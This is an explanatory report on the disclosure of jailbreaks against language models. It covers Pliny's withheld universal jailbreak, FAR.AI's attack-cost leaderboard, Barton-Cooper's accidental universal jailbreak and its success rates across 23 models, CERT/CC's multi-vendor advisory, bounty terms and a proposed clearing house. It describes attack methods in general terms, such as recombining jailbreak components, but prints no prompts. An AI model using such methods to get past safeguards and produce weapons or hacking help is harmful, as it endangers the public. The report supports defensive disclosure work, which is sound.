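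Pliny was also the hacker in the dispute over Fable 5. Shortly after its launch on 9 June 2026, he claimed to have obtained harmful answers about cybersecurity and chemistry, and he later published what he described as the model's hidden instructions. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic did not confirm that the instructions were authentic and said his examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards. SecurityWeek notes that Fable 5 automatically hands sensitive requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Readers may therefore be unable to tell from a posted answer alone which model wrote it.

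On 24 July 2026, the day Willison (2026) noted the launch of Claude Opus 5, Pliny announced that he had a universal jailbreak and would not publish it. He said he wanted to avoid more bans on models. He was probably thinking of the previous month. On 12 June, the US government had imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone and restored access on 1 July. 0DIN says that one researcher's jailbreak helped bring this about, though accounts of the cause differ.

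Pliny's reason concerns how governments react to jailbreaks rather than the usual worry that criminals will use them. It also complicates the argument that publication informs policymakers, because they may well respond by restricting a model that most people use harmlessly. Someone who wants information to be free could therefore reduce everyone else's access to it by publishing a single jailbreak.

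Pliny does not appear to have released the jailbreak by early December 2026, and no developer or independent tester has publicly confirmed that it worked as he described. His announcement may still have encouraged skilled attackers to search for something similar, and it gave the public no way to judge whether his claim was true.

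## The case for restricting what is published

Unlike Pliny, most people who argue for restriction worry mainly about criminals and terrorists. They usually accept that researchers should report that a weakness exists and roughly how serious it is, but want them to withhold whatever an attacker could use directly, such as prompts, code and sometimes the names of the weakest models.

### What attackers gain and defenders don't

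The case for restricting publication is strongest for ready-made jailbreak prompts, which take almost no skill to use. The model's developer needs the exact prompt to reproduce the problem, but can receive it privately.

Publishing a jailbreak technique is riskier when it works on open-weight models, because attackers can keep using it against copies that the developer cannot fix. Maple and colleagues, who tested only open-weight models, consider disclosure especially risky for these models, and when an attack works on many models or is easy to repeat at scale.

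However, open-weight models are already easy to misuse. Xander Davies estimates in *State of Jailbreaks* that they are about 15 times easier to break than closed models, and sellers offer versions without refusals. One more jailbreak may therefore give attackers little they couldn't already get. It matters more if the technique also works on better-protected closed models, or on a new open-weight model whose safeguards have held up so far.

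Publishing a weakness protects people only if someone then acts on it. Shevlane and Dafoe cite a legal scholar's comparison with armies, which keep the positions of their land mines secret partly because they have little to learn from outsiders. AI developers can learn from outsiders, but some make it hard to report jailbreaks to them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google directs people to the feedback options in its products, which offer no way to describe the method behind a harmful answer. SpaceXAI provides an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of chemical weapon instructions, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that some companies avoid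 acknowledging reports because a written record could help someone sue them for negligence.

If a company ignores a private warning about a jailbreak, it may also be slow to respond to the public pressure that supporters of openness would apply by publishing. Until it responds, anyone can use the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it unsafe to post a powerful jailbreak before a fix, even when the finder has nowhere suitable to report it.

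Comparisons between models can help attackers without describing any technique. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) presents a ranking by FAR.AI, the nonprofit that Gleave leads. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts, used a program to recombine them, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. It then estimated how much an attacker with the same toolkit would need to spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

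The cost of developing a jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold between models. An attack that obtained harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain tested cost $58 to develop, and one for its weakest domain cost $24. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one in this way would cost more than $14,000.

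FAR.AI points out that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others, and that a public ranking shows them where to start. It published the ranking anyway to hold developers to account. It says that defences already exist for every weakness it found and that competitors are using them, so the weaker companies could catch up without a scientific breakthrough. It also withheld some attacks.

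The ranking probably saves an attacker little time, because trying the same request on four chatbots takes minutes. Customers and governments would find it much harder to make a systematic comparison themselves. The case for restricting rankings is therefore weaker than the case for restricting prompts, though it grows stronger as the results become more detailed and show which model is weakest on which subject.

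### Whether routine jailbreak papers help defenders

Some researchers object to many jailbreak papers because the papers are not very useful, rather than because they could be misused. *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), a post on ICLR Blogposts, the blog of a major machine-learning conference, argues that academics have turned jailbreaking into a competition for slightly higher success rates. A typical paper takes a known weakness, such as the effect of role-play, and shows that a new variation works 5% more often on certain models. Developers already know that role-play can work, so they learn little from another fictional scenario. The post adds that researchers still test models with one of the earliest automated attacks rather than its slightly better successors.

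According to the post, security researchers took a different approach to buffer overflows, software flaws in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. After an early article explained how to exploit them, the field did not produce hundreds of papers on minor variations. The important contributions were fundamentally new ways to exploit the flaw, and defences against it. The author would similarly like conferences to accept jailbreak papers that break a supposedly robust defence or examine new kinds of system, such as AI agents. A paper showing that a small change gets around a recent patch would not qualify, because researchers already know that such patches leave the underlying weakness in place.

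If the author is right, many papers have little benefit, and publishing them could do more harm than good even if they help attackers only modestly. But a paper that merely varies a known technique also gives attackers few new ideas. It helps them mainly if it includes tested prompts or working code, so the argument supports withholding these materials more than withholding the paper. The argument also leaves open what to do with the papers that the author considers worthwhile, because a new way to break a strong defence can teach both developers and attackers a great deal.

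The author also responds to colleagues' objections. Some said that researchers find it hard to judge the importance of their own work, and others that even incremental papers bring people into the field and build knowledge. The author largely agrees but would rather see those people work on more promising problems. Colleagues also objected that models are becoming more robust. The author attributes most of this progress to closed commercial systems with many components, and worries that these systems are harder to evaluate because they are closed. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument against routine papers and still want researchers to publish the rest in full.

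The post is an opinion piece and doesn't count how many papers are routine. Later work also suggests that small variations can matter more than its author allows. Like the agents in *Claudini*, FAR.AI made progress by recombining known parts, and it found hundreds of jailbreaks for the two weaker models in its ranking. An incremental paper can supply one of those parts, which makes it more useful both to people who test models and to attackers.

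### A safety tool that became a jailbreak

Risk is easier to recognise in a paper about a new attack than in a tool built for safety research. In August 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper was working at MATS, an AI safety research programme, on monitors that detect when an AI agent is covertly misbehaving. To train them, he built a tool that used language models to generate realistic data, and he planned to release the code. On 9 September he began to wonder whether someone could misuse a prompt inside the tool. After two or three hours of changes, the prompt had become a universal jailbreak that worked reliably on one model. Within about three days he had confirmed that it worked unchanged on three of the four leading models he tried.

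Barton-Cooper later tested the jailbreak on 23 models from seven companies. He used 179 harmful requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Another AI model graded the answers, and only a perfect score counted as a success. The jailbreak succeeded 84% to 100% of the time on the nine most vulnerable models, and 19 of the 23 models gave at least one fully harmful answer. The exceptions were Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and three recent Claude models. An older Claude model answered every request, so Anthropic has evidently improved its safeguards a great deal since.

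A high score from an automated judge doesn't prove that an answer would be useful to an attacker. Barton-Cooper therefore had a biologist at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, review some of the biology answers. The biologist found that some technical instructions were incomplete or scientifically wrong, but that the models still gave extensive, usable detail on especially dangerous topics. About 1% of the apparent successes were borderline cases that the judge had probably misclassified. Some models also answered part of the requests without any jailbreak, so the success rates overstate how much difference the jailbreak made.

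Barton-Cooper was unsure how much he could safely publish. One reason to publish was that the techniques in his prompt were already public, and only their combination was new. He also thought that the results for each model could help developers improve their defences, and he wanted the public to know that some companies were releasing powerful models without safeguards that their competitors already used. FAR.AI had set a precedent by recently publishing a similar amount of detail. But he worried that even a limited description might let a malicious reader reconstruct the attack, and he recognised that the results for each model could also direct attackers to the easiest targets.

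In 2026 he published the results by model and a general account of the known techniques, but withheld the prompt and the details of how he had combined them. He had started reporting the jailbreak to developers in September 2025 and gave the prompt to those he reached. Other affected companies and government AI safety institutes can ask for the full version. Some developers fixed the problem, while others released new models that were still vulnerable. SpaceXAI's later models were much more resistant, but the company has not confirmed whether it acted on his report.

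This was a reasonable compromise. Readers who have only the success rates still have to find a working attack, while the prompt itself could have been used at once. However, the redactions also make the results less useful to researchers trying to build a defence. Barton-Cooper removed each of the prompt's six parts in turn to see how much it mattered, and found that one made no difference and that the importance of the others varied between models. He identifies the parts only by number, and researchers would need to know what they were. The benefit of secrecy may also be temporary, since another jailbreaker independently developed a similar approach.

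The case is a warning about materials nobody would think of as an attack. A publication rule covering only jailbreak papers would not have applied to Barton-Cooper's tool. He advises safety researchers to consider, before releasing software designed to make models misbehave, how many changes would turn it into a working jailbreak.

### Deciding what to withhold

Barton-Cooper thinks that an independent researcher having to make these decisions is a sign that an institution is missing. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, has more formal rules, which it applied to its jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. Maple and colleagues judged all their materials by the worst harm that release could realistically cause, rather than the harm they would typically expect. For each subject, they considered how severe and widespread the harm would be, whether it could be reversed, and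 whether the content had any lawful use. They also considered how sophisticated the likely attackers were and whether a lack of information was holding them back, since publication makes less difference if attackers mainly lack materials or equipment.

Under these rules, MLCommons publishes an overall grade for each model. It publishes results for each type of harm and each category of attack only as averages across all eight models, so readers can't tell which model is weakest on which subject. It also withholds the names of the specific attacks. Before publication, it showed preliminary results and the proposed rules to members of its working group and to outside experts.

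Maple and colleagues don't expect to publish anything more detailed than averages across models for weapons that could kill many people, but they do expect to publish results for individual models on child sexual exploitation. Child-safety experts said these would be valuable to organisations that respond to such abuse. Maple and colleagues are waiting until they can report margins of error, which their automated judge doesn't yet allow, because they think results this sensitive have to be accurate.

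Barton-Cooper and FAR.AI chose differently on weapons and named the models that failed. This may be justified because most of these models run on their developers' servers, so developers can fix them in response to public criticism. MLCommons tested only open-weight models, where criticism can improve only the next version. But Barton-Cooper also named open-weight models, so this doesn't fully explain the different choices.

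*ADVERSA* withholds material less consistently. In it, an independent researcher tested three commercial models on five harmful tasks, and four of the 15 conversations produced a jailbreak. The paper omits the successful prompts and the descriptions of two tasks, which he considers too risky to publish, but it lists the release of the AI model that wrote the prompts as a contribution. He had trained this model specially because ordinary ones often refuse such work. In early experiments, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write an attack.

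Releasing the attack model removes that obstacle for other people too. The model is not especially powerful. It failed in 11 of the 15 conversations, and in longer trials it gradually abandoned its task and began to thank the model it was supposed to attack. But anyone who can run it has less need for the withheld prompts, as with the models that Limbach and colleagues released.

### Whether redaction mainly hurts honest researchers

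The main objection to restriction is that it burdens honest researchers more than attackers. An attacker can make do with a rough copy of a technique, or use an older one that still works. A researcher who wants to compare two defences needs the exact attack. People had similar doubts about OpenAI's decision to withhold the full version of GPT-2 in 2019. Shevlane and Dafoe describe how two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that malicious groups could easily do the same and that partial publication was therefore futile.

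Researchers have since measured how well AI agents can rebuild jailbreaks from incomplete information. In *Jailbreak Foundry*'s test of five attacks, versions that agents built from the papers alone had an average success rate of 66.5%, compared with 86.3% when the agents could also read the original code. *Paper2Skill* reports a success rate of about 61% when its system received excerpts from throughout each paper, and about 33% when it received only the opening part. Withholding code or details of the method can therefore make copies less effective, but it doesn't reliably prevent them.

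These results partly support the objection to restrictions aimed at skilled attackers, who could use the same kind of agent. They matter less for novices, who may not know how to set one up and would benefit most from a ready-made prompt. A redacted paper may also become more useful to novices over time because, as Shevlane and Dafoe note, publishing an idea often leads other people to do work that makes it easier to apply.

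Unlike attackers, honest researchers can ask for the missing material and explain why they need it. How much this helps depends on who gets access and how quickly. Maple and colleagues give only one example of their controlled access, a review of the attack code by a member organisation of MLCommons. Barton-Cooper offers the full version of his work to AI safety institutes and affected companies, but this leaves out most university researchers. If access remains this narrow, the objection is largely right that redaction hinders honest research, even if it also stops some attackers.

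Secrecy can also make research more reliable. When the prompts in a benchmark are public, developers can train their models to refuse those prompts, and the scores improve even if the models remain vulnerable to slightly different ones. Maple and colleagues therefore want developers to receive only a general description of how their models failed, not the test prompts. This protects the benchmark but gives developers less information for fixing problems. Barton-Cooper wanted a particular jailbreak fixed, so he had good reason to give developers the prompt.

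Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers could put extra effort into defensive tools and publish those, while sharing riskier material only with other scientists. For example, someone who discovers a jailbreak might release a detector for it instead of the prompt, although some attackers would then practise evading the detector.

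## The case for reporting privately first

Supporters of private reporting want the developer to learn about a jailbreak before the public does, as in coordinated disclosure. The developer gets the exact prompt, attackers don't get it while it still works, and the secrecy has an end date.

Reporting privately first is a practice from software security. It can work for language models only if developers accept reports and can repair what researchers find, and people disagree about whether either condition holds.

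### How coordinated disclosure works in software

A researcher who finds a flaw in a program first reports it to the company that makes it, with enough detail for the company's engineers to reproduce the problem. The engineers check the report and decide how serious the flaw is. The researcher and the company then agree on an embargo, during which the researcher keeps the flaw from the public while the company writes and tests a patch. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the embargo traditionally lasted a few months, and that the researcher could still tell other affected parties privately during that time. Once the patch is out, the researcher publishes the details. Users then know why they need the update, and other programmers can look for the same mistake in their own code.

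The end date matters because a company that could extend the embargo forever would have little reason to hurry. Researchers and software companies argued for years before settling on this compromise. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, helped make it normal.

Publishing after a patch still carries some risk. Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes work out how to exploit a flaw from a public report, or from the patch itself, which endangers anyone slow to update. But it agrees with the prevailing view among security researchers that responsible disclosure helps defenders more than attackers.

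Many flaws affect several companies, and a researcher may not know whom to contact at each. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has acted as a go-between since 1988. It takes the report, contacts the affected companies, arranges an embargo and publishes an advisory once fixes are available, so no single company can suppress the finding.

### What changes when the flaw is in a model

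A software patch usually removes the error itself, but a developer can seldom fix a jailbreak this way because it often exploits an ability that the model needs for legitimate work. During the dispute over Fable 5, Willison quoted a critic who argued that the prompts in question worked because they were defensive requests. The critic wrote that Anthropic could not remove the ability "without making the model worse at fixing bugs and verifying patches". Anthropic eventually added a new classifier as the repair, which left the ability in place.

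It is harder to say when an embargo should end for a jailbreak than for a software flaw, because a repair may stop the reported prompt but not a reworded version, and the same prompt may still work on another company's model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers describe a jailbreak in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay, but would allow confidentiality agreements to keep covering the full prompt and the harmful answers. Their version of coordinated disclosure is therefore stricter than the one in software, where researchers commonly publish full technical details eventually, and it has much in common with the case for restriction.

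Google instead concludes from the same difficulty that disclosure programmes do not suit jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both could be right, since blocking a known class is much easier than making a model robust in general. But slow progress is a weak reason for declining reports, because people working on a long-term solution also need to know what currently goes wrong.

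Developers also have more trouble confirming a report, because a prompt that succeeds once may fail the next time. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes that finders state how often the unwanted output appears across relevant prompts. This lets developers decide which reports to handle first and makes it easier to recognise a flaw that carries over to other models.

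The developer of an open-weight model can't completely fix it, however long an embargo lasts, but a private report still lets other companies check whether the technique works on their models.

### One jailbreak, eight companies

CERT/CC has already used its usual procedure for jailbreaks. In 2025 David Kuszmar and Jacob Liddle each reported a jailbreak that worked on different companies' chatbots with almost no change in wording. According to CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), Kuszmar's affected services from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and Liddle's affected seven.

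CERT/CC notified five companies on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and published its advisory on 25 April. The first five had 50 days to respond, while X had only 17. The advisory describes the general idea of each jailbreak but leaves out the prompts. CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks low severity on their own, but more worrying because they worked on so many systems.

The outcome is hard to judge. CERT/CC wrote that various companies had provided statements and changed their services, but the advisory contains only one statement, from DeepSeek. DeepSeek called the report a "traditional jailbreak attack" and promised to keep improving its protections. CERT/CC listed DeepSeek as not affected by Kuszmar's jailbreak, even though the same advisory names it among the affected services. CERT/CC listed the status of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and X as unknown. Some of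 them may have fixed the problem without saying so publicly, but their customers could not learn that from the advisory.

A go-between can therefore enforce a publication date even though it cannot make companies respond. This is still useful, because if CERT/CC had waited for every company to confirm a fix, the advisory might never have appeared.

Kuszmar (2026) later described his work in *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, and called for slower deployment, more transparency and large-scale research into the safety of language models. He also appears to be the researcher who complained in December 2026 that Anthropic did not answer him, since the report of the complaint on the Greek site iGuRu.gr links to his article and names the jailbreak that CERT/CC credits to him. According to that report, the researcher had found seven jailbreaks,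 two of which worked on Claude. He reported both to Anthropic, which marked them as resolved. A few days before the company's stock market listing, he tried one again and found that exactly the same prompts worked.

This is one researcher's account, and there is no known public reply from Anthropic. If he is right, the jailbreak worked more than a year and a half after CERT/CC first notified the company, possibly because Anthropic has replaced its models several times since then. A fix to one model may not carry over to the next, and a company that has closed a report may not think to test the jailbreak again. Software companies use regression tests to check every new version for old bugs. AI developers could do the same with reported jailbreaks, much as 0DIN does with its catalogue.

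### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

Most AI companies are poorly prepared to receive such reports. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that only 16% of vendors, mostly companies that provide models, specified which AI problems they would or would not accept reports about. Another 44%, many of them developers of generative AI applications, did not mention AI in their policies. The remaining 39% dismissed reports about AI or had no reporting mechanism.

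Barton-Cooper and Gleave found specific routes for reporting jailbreaks at only two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. The table shows the situation in August 2026.

| Developer | Route for reporting a jailbreak | Main conditions or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for cyberattacks with Fable 5 | Open programme on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform | No payment and no confidentiality agreement; the finder agrees the timing of publication with Anthropic |
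| Anthropic, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Bounty for accepted participants | Confidentiality agreement that continues after a repair |
| OpenAI, for the same weapons | Bounty for accepted participants | Confidentiality agreement covering prompts, answers, findings and communications |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a form for legal complaints | No way to explain the method and no promise of action |
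| SpaceXAI | Email address | Outside the company's bounty programme |
| Meta | No specific route | Outside the company's programme for security flaws |

Anthropic's bounty began as an invitation-only programme. An early version offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks in high-risk subjects and let participants test a protection system before its release. The current programme takes reports from accepted participants all year and gives them free access to Anthropic's most advanced model with the classifiers then in use. Participants may use this access only for authorised red-teaming.

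The newer programme for Fable 5 is much closer to coordinated disclosure. Anyone can submit a jailbreak, publish it once the timing suits both sides, and report it to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference between Anthropic's programmes better than the severity of the risks does. Anthropic launched the newer programme after the US government's intervention over Fable 5, when it had a strong incentive to show that it took cyber jailbreaks seriously.

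Defenders can often patch software that a jailbroken model helps someone attack, but they have no equally quick remedy for a biological weapon. This difference may justify more caution about what a researcher publishes on biology than on cybersecurity, but it would not justify making jailbreaks hard to report to Anthropic. Someone outside the bounty may find a jailbreak just as dangerous as one found by a participant.

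OpenAI's biology bounty has met similar criticism. Users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, objected that the GPT-5.5 version silenced participants, gave them no recourse if OpenAI rejected a submission, and left everyone else without a responsible way to report. One user was interested in the work but thought signing the agreement was "a lot to ask". Forum comments can't show how many skilled people stayed away, but OpenAI could miss a serious jailbreak if even a few did.

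CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours of starting its tests. Developers should therefore expect reports throughout a model's life, and a bounty open for only a month or two will miss many of them.

### What confidentiality agreements prevent

A company has good reason to ask for silence until it has fixed a jailbreak, but the bounty agreements go much further. Anthropic's agreement bars participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without its express consent, and OpenAI's covers everything from the prompts to the correspondence. Participants therefore complete the private stage of coordinated disclosure but may never be allowed to publish their findings.

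Some of the harm falls on other companies. A jailbreak that works on Claude may also work on GPT or Gemini, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that the agreements don't clearly allow the finder to warn anyone else. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, by contrast, Anthropic tells people who find ordinary security flaws in its websites, applications and other internet-facing systems to send a separate report to every AI company affected.

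Under its general security bounty, Anthropic also supports researchers' right to publish ordinary security flaws. It asks them to coordinate the timing, and they must not reveal even that a flaw exists until they receive written confirmation. The company could apply similar rules to weapons jailbreaks while keeping the prompts secret.

Bounties for ordinary software have also moved toward permanent secrecy. Legal scholars have documented how confidentiality agreements are weakening the older norms, and Moussouris has asked why anyone would sign one to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, perhaps without being paid. Researchers who find the terms unreasonable can instead post their jailbreak on X or sell it. Anthropic has warned that a lack of legitimate, well-paid channels could lead a malicious finder to the black market. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to an independent researcher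 who publicly released six Microsoft vulnerabilities, and treat the case as a warning to companies that threaten researchers or break promises to them.

The agreements that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want would still keep prompts and harmful answers confidential. The finder could inform governments and other affected companies at once, and could publish a general account after a repair or a reasonable waiting period. Developers would seem to lose no legitimate protection under these terms, provided that the public account is general enough. That can be hard to judge, as Barton-Cooper found with his accidental jailbreak.

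### Who decides how serious a jailbreak is

The developer that receives a report normally grades its severity, often against unpublished criteria. It also has an interest in a low grade, because companies like to announce that their models withstood outside testing, and they can't if a universal jailbreak is confirmed. FAR.AI tests models for many leading developers before release, but even its staff find that companies dispute the severity of their findings and set repair schedules without consulting them.

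Developers have information that outsiders lack. A researcher may get past a model's refusal training without knowing whether account monitoring would have stopped a real attacker. An Anthropic spokesperson made this point about the company's layers of protection in The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026): "Bypassing one doesn't bypass the others". This is a sensible reason to let the developer assess a report first, but it doesn't explain why the developer should also have the final word.

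The dispute over Fable 5 showed how hard it is for the public to assess a confidential finding, since most readers had no way to check the claims reported about it. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), published while the government's restrictions were in force, people familiar with Amazon's concerns said the jailbreak let the model write proofs of concept, which security teams often use to understand and fix flaws. Moussouris, who had seen a copy of Amazon's findings, said the prompts supported defensive work. Alex Stamos, who had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute, said the behaviour did not appear to be unique to Anthropic's models.

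A common scale would make such arguments easier to settle, and Anthropic has worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft one for cyber jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want every developer to publish criteria detailed enough for a subject expert to apply. They would also let researchers appeal to an independent expert. A company's leaders could overrule that expert, but the company would have to include the decision in its published statistics, so repeatedly grading too low would damage its reputation.

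### Legal protection for researchers

To find a jailbreak, a researcher has to try to obtain harmful answers. Developers' terms of use generally forbid this, so the developer could close the researcher's account or take legal action. In software security, companies often address this risk with a safe harbour, a promise not to pursue people who look for flaws in good faith and follow the company's rules.

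Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that these promises may not clearly apply to jailbreaks if a company excludes jailbreaks from its security programme. A researcher who finds one in such a company's model has neither a proper place to report it nor a clear assurance that reporting is safe. The problem grows when research covers several companies. Barton-Cooper tested 23 models from seven companies, and a promise from one would not have covered his work on the other six companies' models.

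Permission does not always help, as Limbach and colleagues found when OpenAI suspended their approved account. Automated monitoring may not distinguish an approved tester from an attacker, since both send the same kinds of requests. A useful safe harbour would therefore need a way to mark approved accounts and correct mistakes quickly.

A company also cannot make promises on a government's behalf. Axios reported that the Fable 5 dispute raised the question of whether the US government was creating unwritten rules for AI security research. The administration also described a security researcher in the dispute as a "radical Democrat". Researchers who see a jailbreak report become political may decide it is safer not to report the next one, even to a company that welcomes reports.

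Developers have legal worries too. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm caused with advanced AI, but retreated after public criticism. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite this to support their suspicion about unacknowledged reports. The testimony shows that liability concerns OpenAI, but a company can fear lawsuits and still conclude that ignoring a warning would look worse in court than acting on it.

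### A clearing house for jailbreaks

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organisation that would do for jailbreaks what CERT/CC does for software flaws. Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak affecting four companies' models. After an identity check, the researcher would send the organisation one report. Its staff would grade the jailbreak on a common scale, with help from outside specialists who could tell whether the models' answers were dangerous. They would then notify all four companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set an embargo long enough for the companies to fix the problem.

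During the embargo, the clearing house would help the companies share what they learned, for example by hosting data for training classifiers. Afterwards, it would help the researcher publish an account and would pay the researcher a reward from money the companies had contributed. It would also publish figures on how often jailbreaks occurred, how serious they were and how long each company took to fix them. Customers and policymakers currently have no comparable record.

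A clearing house would hold a large collection of working jailbreaks, which would attract thieves. People might also doubt its independence because the companies would fund it, though fixed contributions could reduce that problem. The companies would have to cooperate as well, and CERT/CC's experience in 2025 suggests that some might not reply. A public record of who failed to respond would put pressure on them, but it could not force them to fix the flaws.

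Companies already share some of this information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have an agreement that allows it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want them to use the agreement more and to disclose how often they do. Without those figures, a researcher who reports a jailbreak to Anthropic can't know whether OpenAI will hear about it.

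Academic researchers have begun to build part of the proposed system. Myers, writing for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, described an earlier plan for standard flaw reports and a "Disclosure Coordination Center". Shayne Longpre, one of the researchers involved, said then that the plan "can't just be a framework on paper". *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 1 July 2026) announced FLARE-AI, a free, open-source reporting system. It lets anyone report a flaw in a general-purpose AI system and sends the report to everyone who needs it.

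The accompanying paper, *FLARE-AI* (2026), audited 12 existing reporting systems and found that people often did not know what to report or where, and that recipients rarely passed reports on. Anyone warning several companies had to fill in a different form for each, and the reports often lacked the information companies needed to set priorities.

FLARE-AI can pass a report to VINCE, the system that CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosures. According to Carnegie Mellon University, specialists then review the report and, if they think disclosure is warranted, arrange it with the affected developers and with companies whose products use their models. The specialists can also publish an advisory and assign a CVE number, the standard identifier that security teams use to track a flaw. This could help with jailbreaks because a business that uses someone else's model may otherwise never hear that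 its product is affected.

FLARE-AI launched as a demonstration, and Zhu and colleagues said it delivered reports to just a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call it a first step and acknowledge that it depends on developers choosing to take part. Sending a report to many recipients also creates more copies of it, which matters little for most flaws. But a universal jailbreak for biological weapons would call for tighter control, such as giving the full prompt only to developers who can fix the problem and a general description to everyone else.

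## The comparison with gain-of-function research in biology

More than a decade before anyone jailbroke a chatbot, biologists were arguing about whether to publish research that could help people do harm. They disagreed about gain-of-function research, which gives organisms new or stronger properties. The disputed experiments make pathogens more dangerous, usually to learn how a natural outbreak might develop. Since 2011 the US government has tried publication advice, a funding pause, several review systems and finally a funding ban, so there is a long record of how such controls work in practice.

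### The bird flu papers

In the early 2000s, the H5N1 bird flu virus killed more than 60% of the people it was known to have infected, but it rarely spread between people. Scientists feared that it might evolve to spread more easily. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, two laboratories looked for genetic changes that would help it spread among mammals, so that health authorities could watch for those changes. Ron Fouchier led the team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, led the other. The US government funded both teams. Each produced a virus that did not exist in nature and spread more easily among mammals.

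Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him calling his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". He had submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The editors asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel advising the US government, to review both. In December the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains that the board's members mainly feared someone would use the details to make a weapon. They did not think the possible benefits for vaccines, treatments and monitoring birds justified that risk. At first they worried less about accidents in other laboratories that might repeat the experiments.

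The board wanted the journals to print the findings without the details needed to replicate the work. Authorised researchers would still receive everything, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* notes that there was no precedent for withholding publicly funded results on these grounds after scientists had submitted them to a journal.

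In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop this kind of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* describes how three leading flu researchers argued for resuming once some countries had met the conditions for doing the work safely.

The plan to redact the papers failed much sooner. Experts who met at the World Health Organization in February 2012 concluded that nobody could set up a system for sharing the missing details quickly enough. In March the advisory board reviewed revised manuscripts and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

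Biologists call this an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information. The bird flu papers, an example used in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, show how hard such information is to contain. By the time the board saw the manuscripts, Fouchier had told a conference that the experiment worked, and the press had reported it. A competent laboratory therefore knew the experiment was worth trying. The mutations in his virus had also all appeared in natural strains, though not all in the same one. This made the research more valuable as a warning, because the virus might already have been evolving in that direction. It also meant the board could hide only which mutations mattered and how the team had found them.

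### Reviews, pauses and a ban

Before the bird flu papers, the US government was slow to regulate dual-use biology. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* notes that the board had proposed a system of oversight in June 2007 and was still waiting for an official response in late 2011. Within months of the dispute, the government issued a policy that required agencies, from March 2012, to review research that might make certain pathogens more lethal or transmissible. According to FAS (2012), a policy organisation founded by scientists, the government could classify the research or stop funding it if milder measures weren't enough.

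Attention then moved from weapons to accidents. In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories admitted to mishandling anthrax and bird flu samples, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government building. That October, the White House paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals, and asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily.

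The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework for reviewing these experiments before it funded them. A panel weighed the risks and benefits of each proposal it received, but the agency that wanted to fund an experiment decided whether to refer it. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects in the following years.

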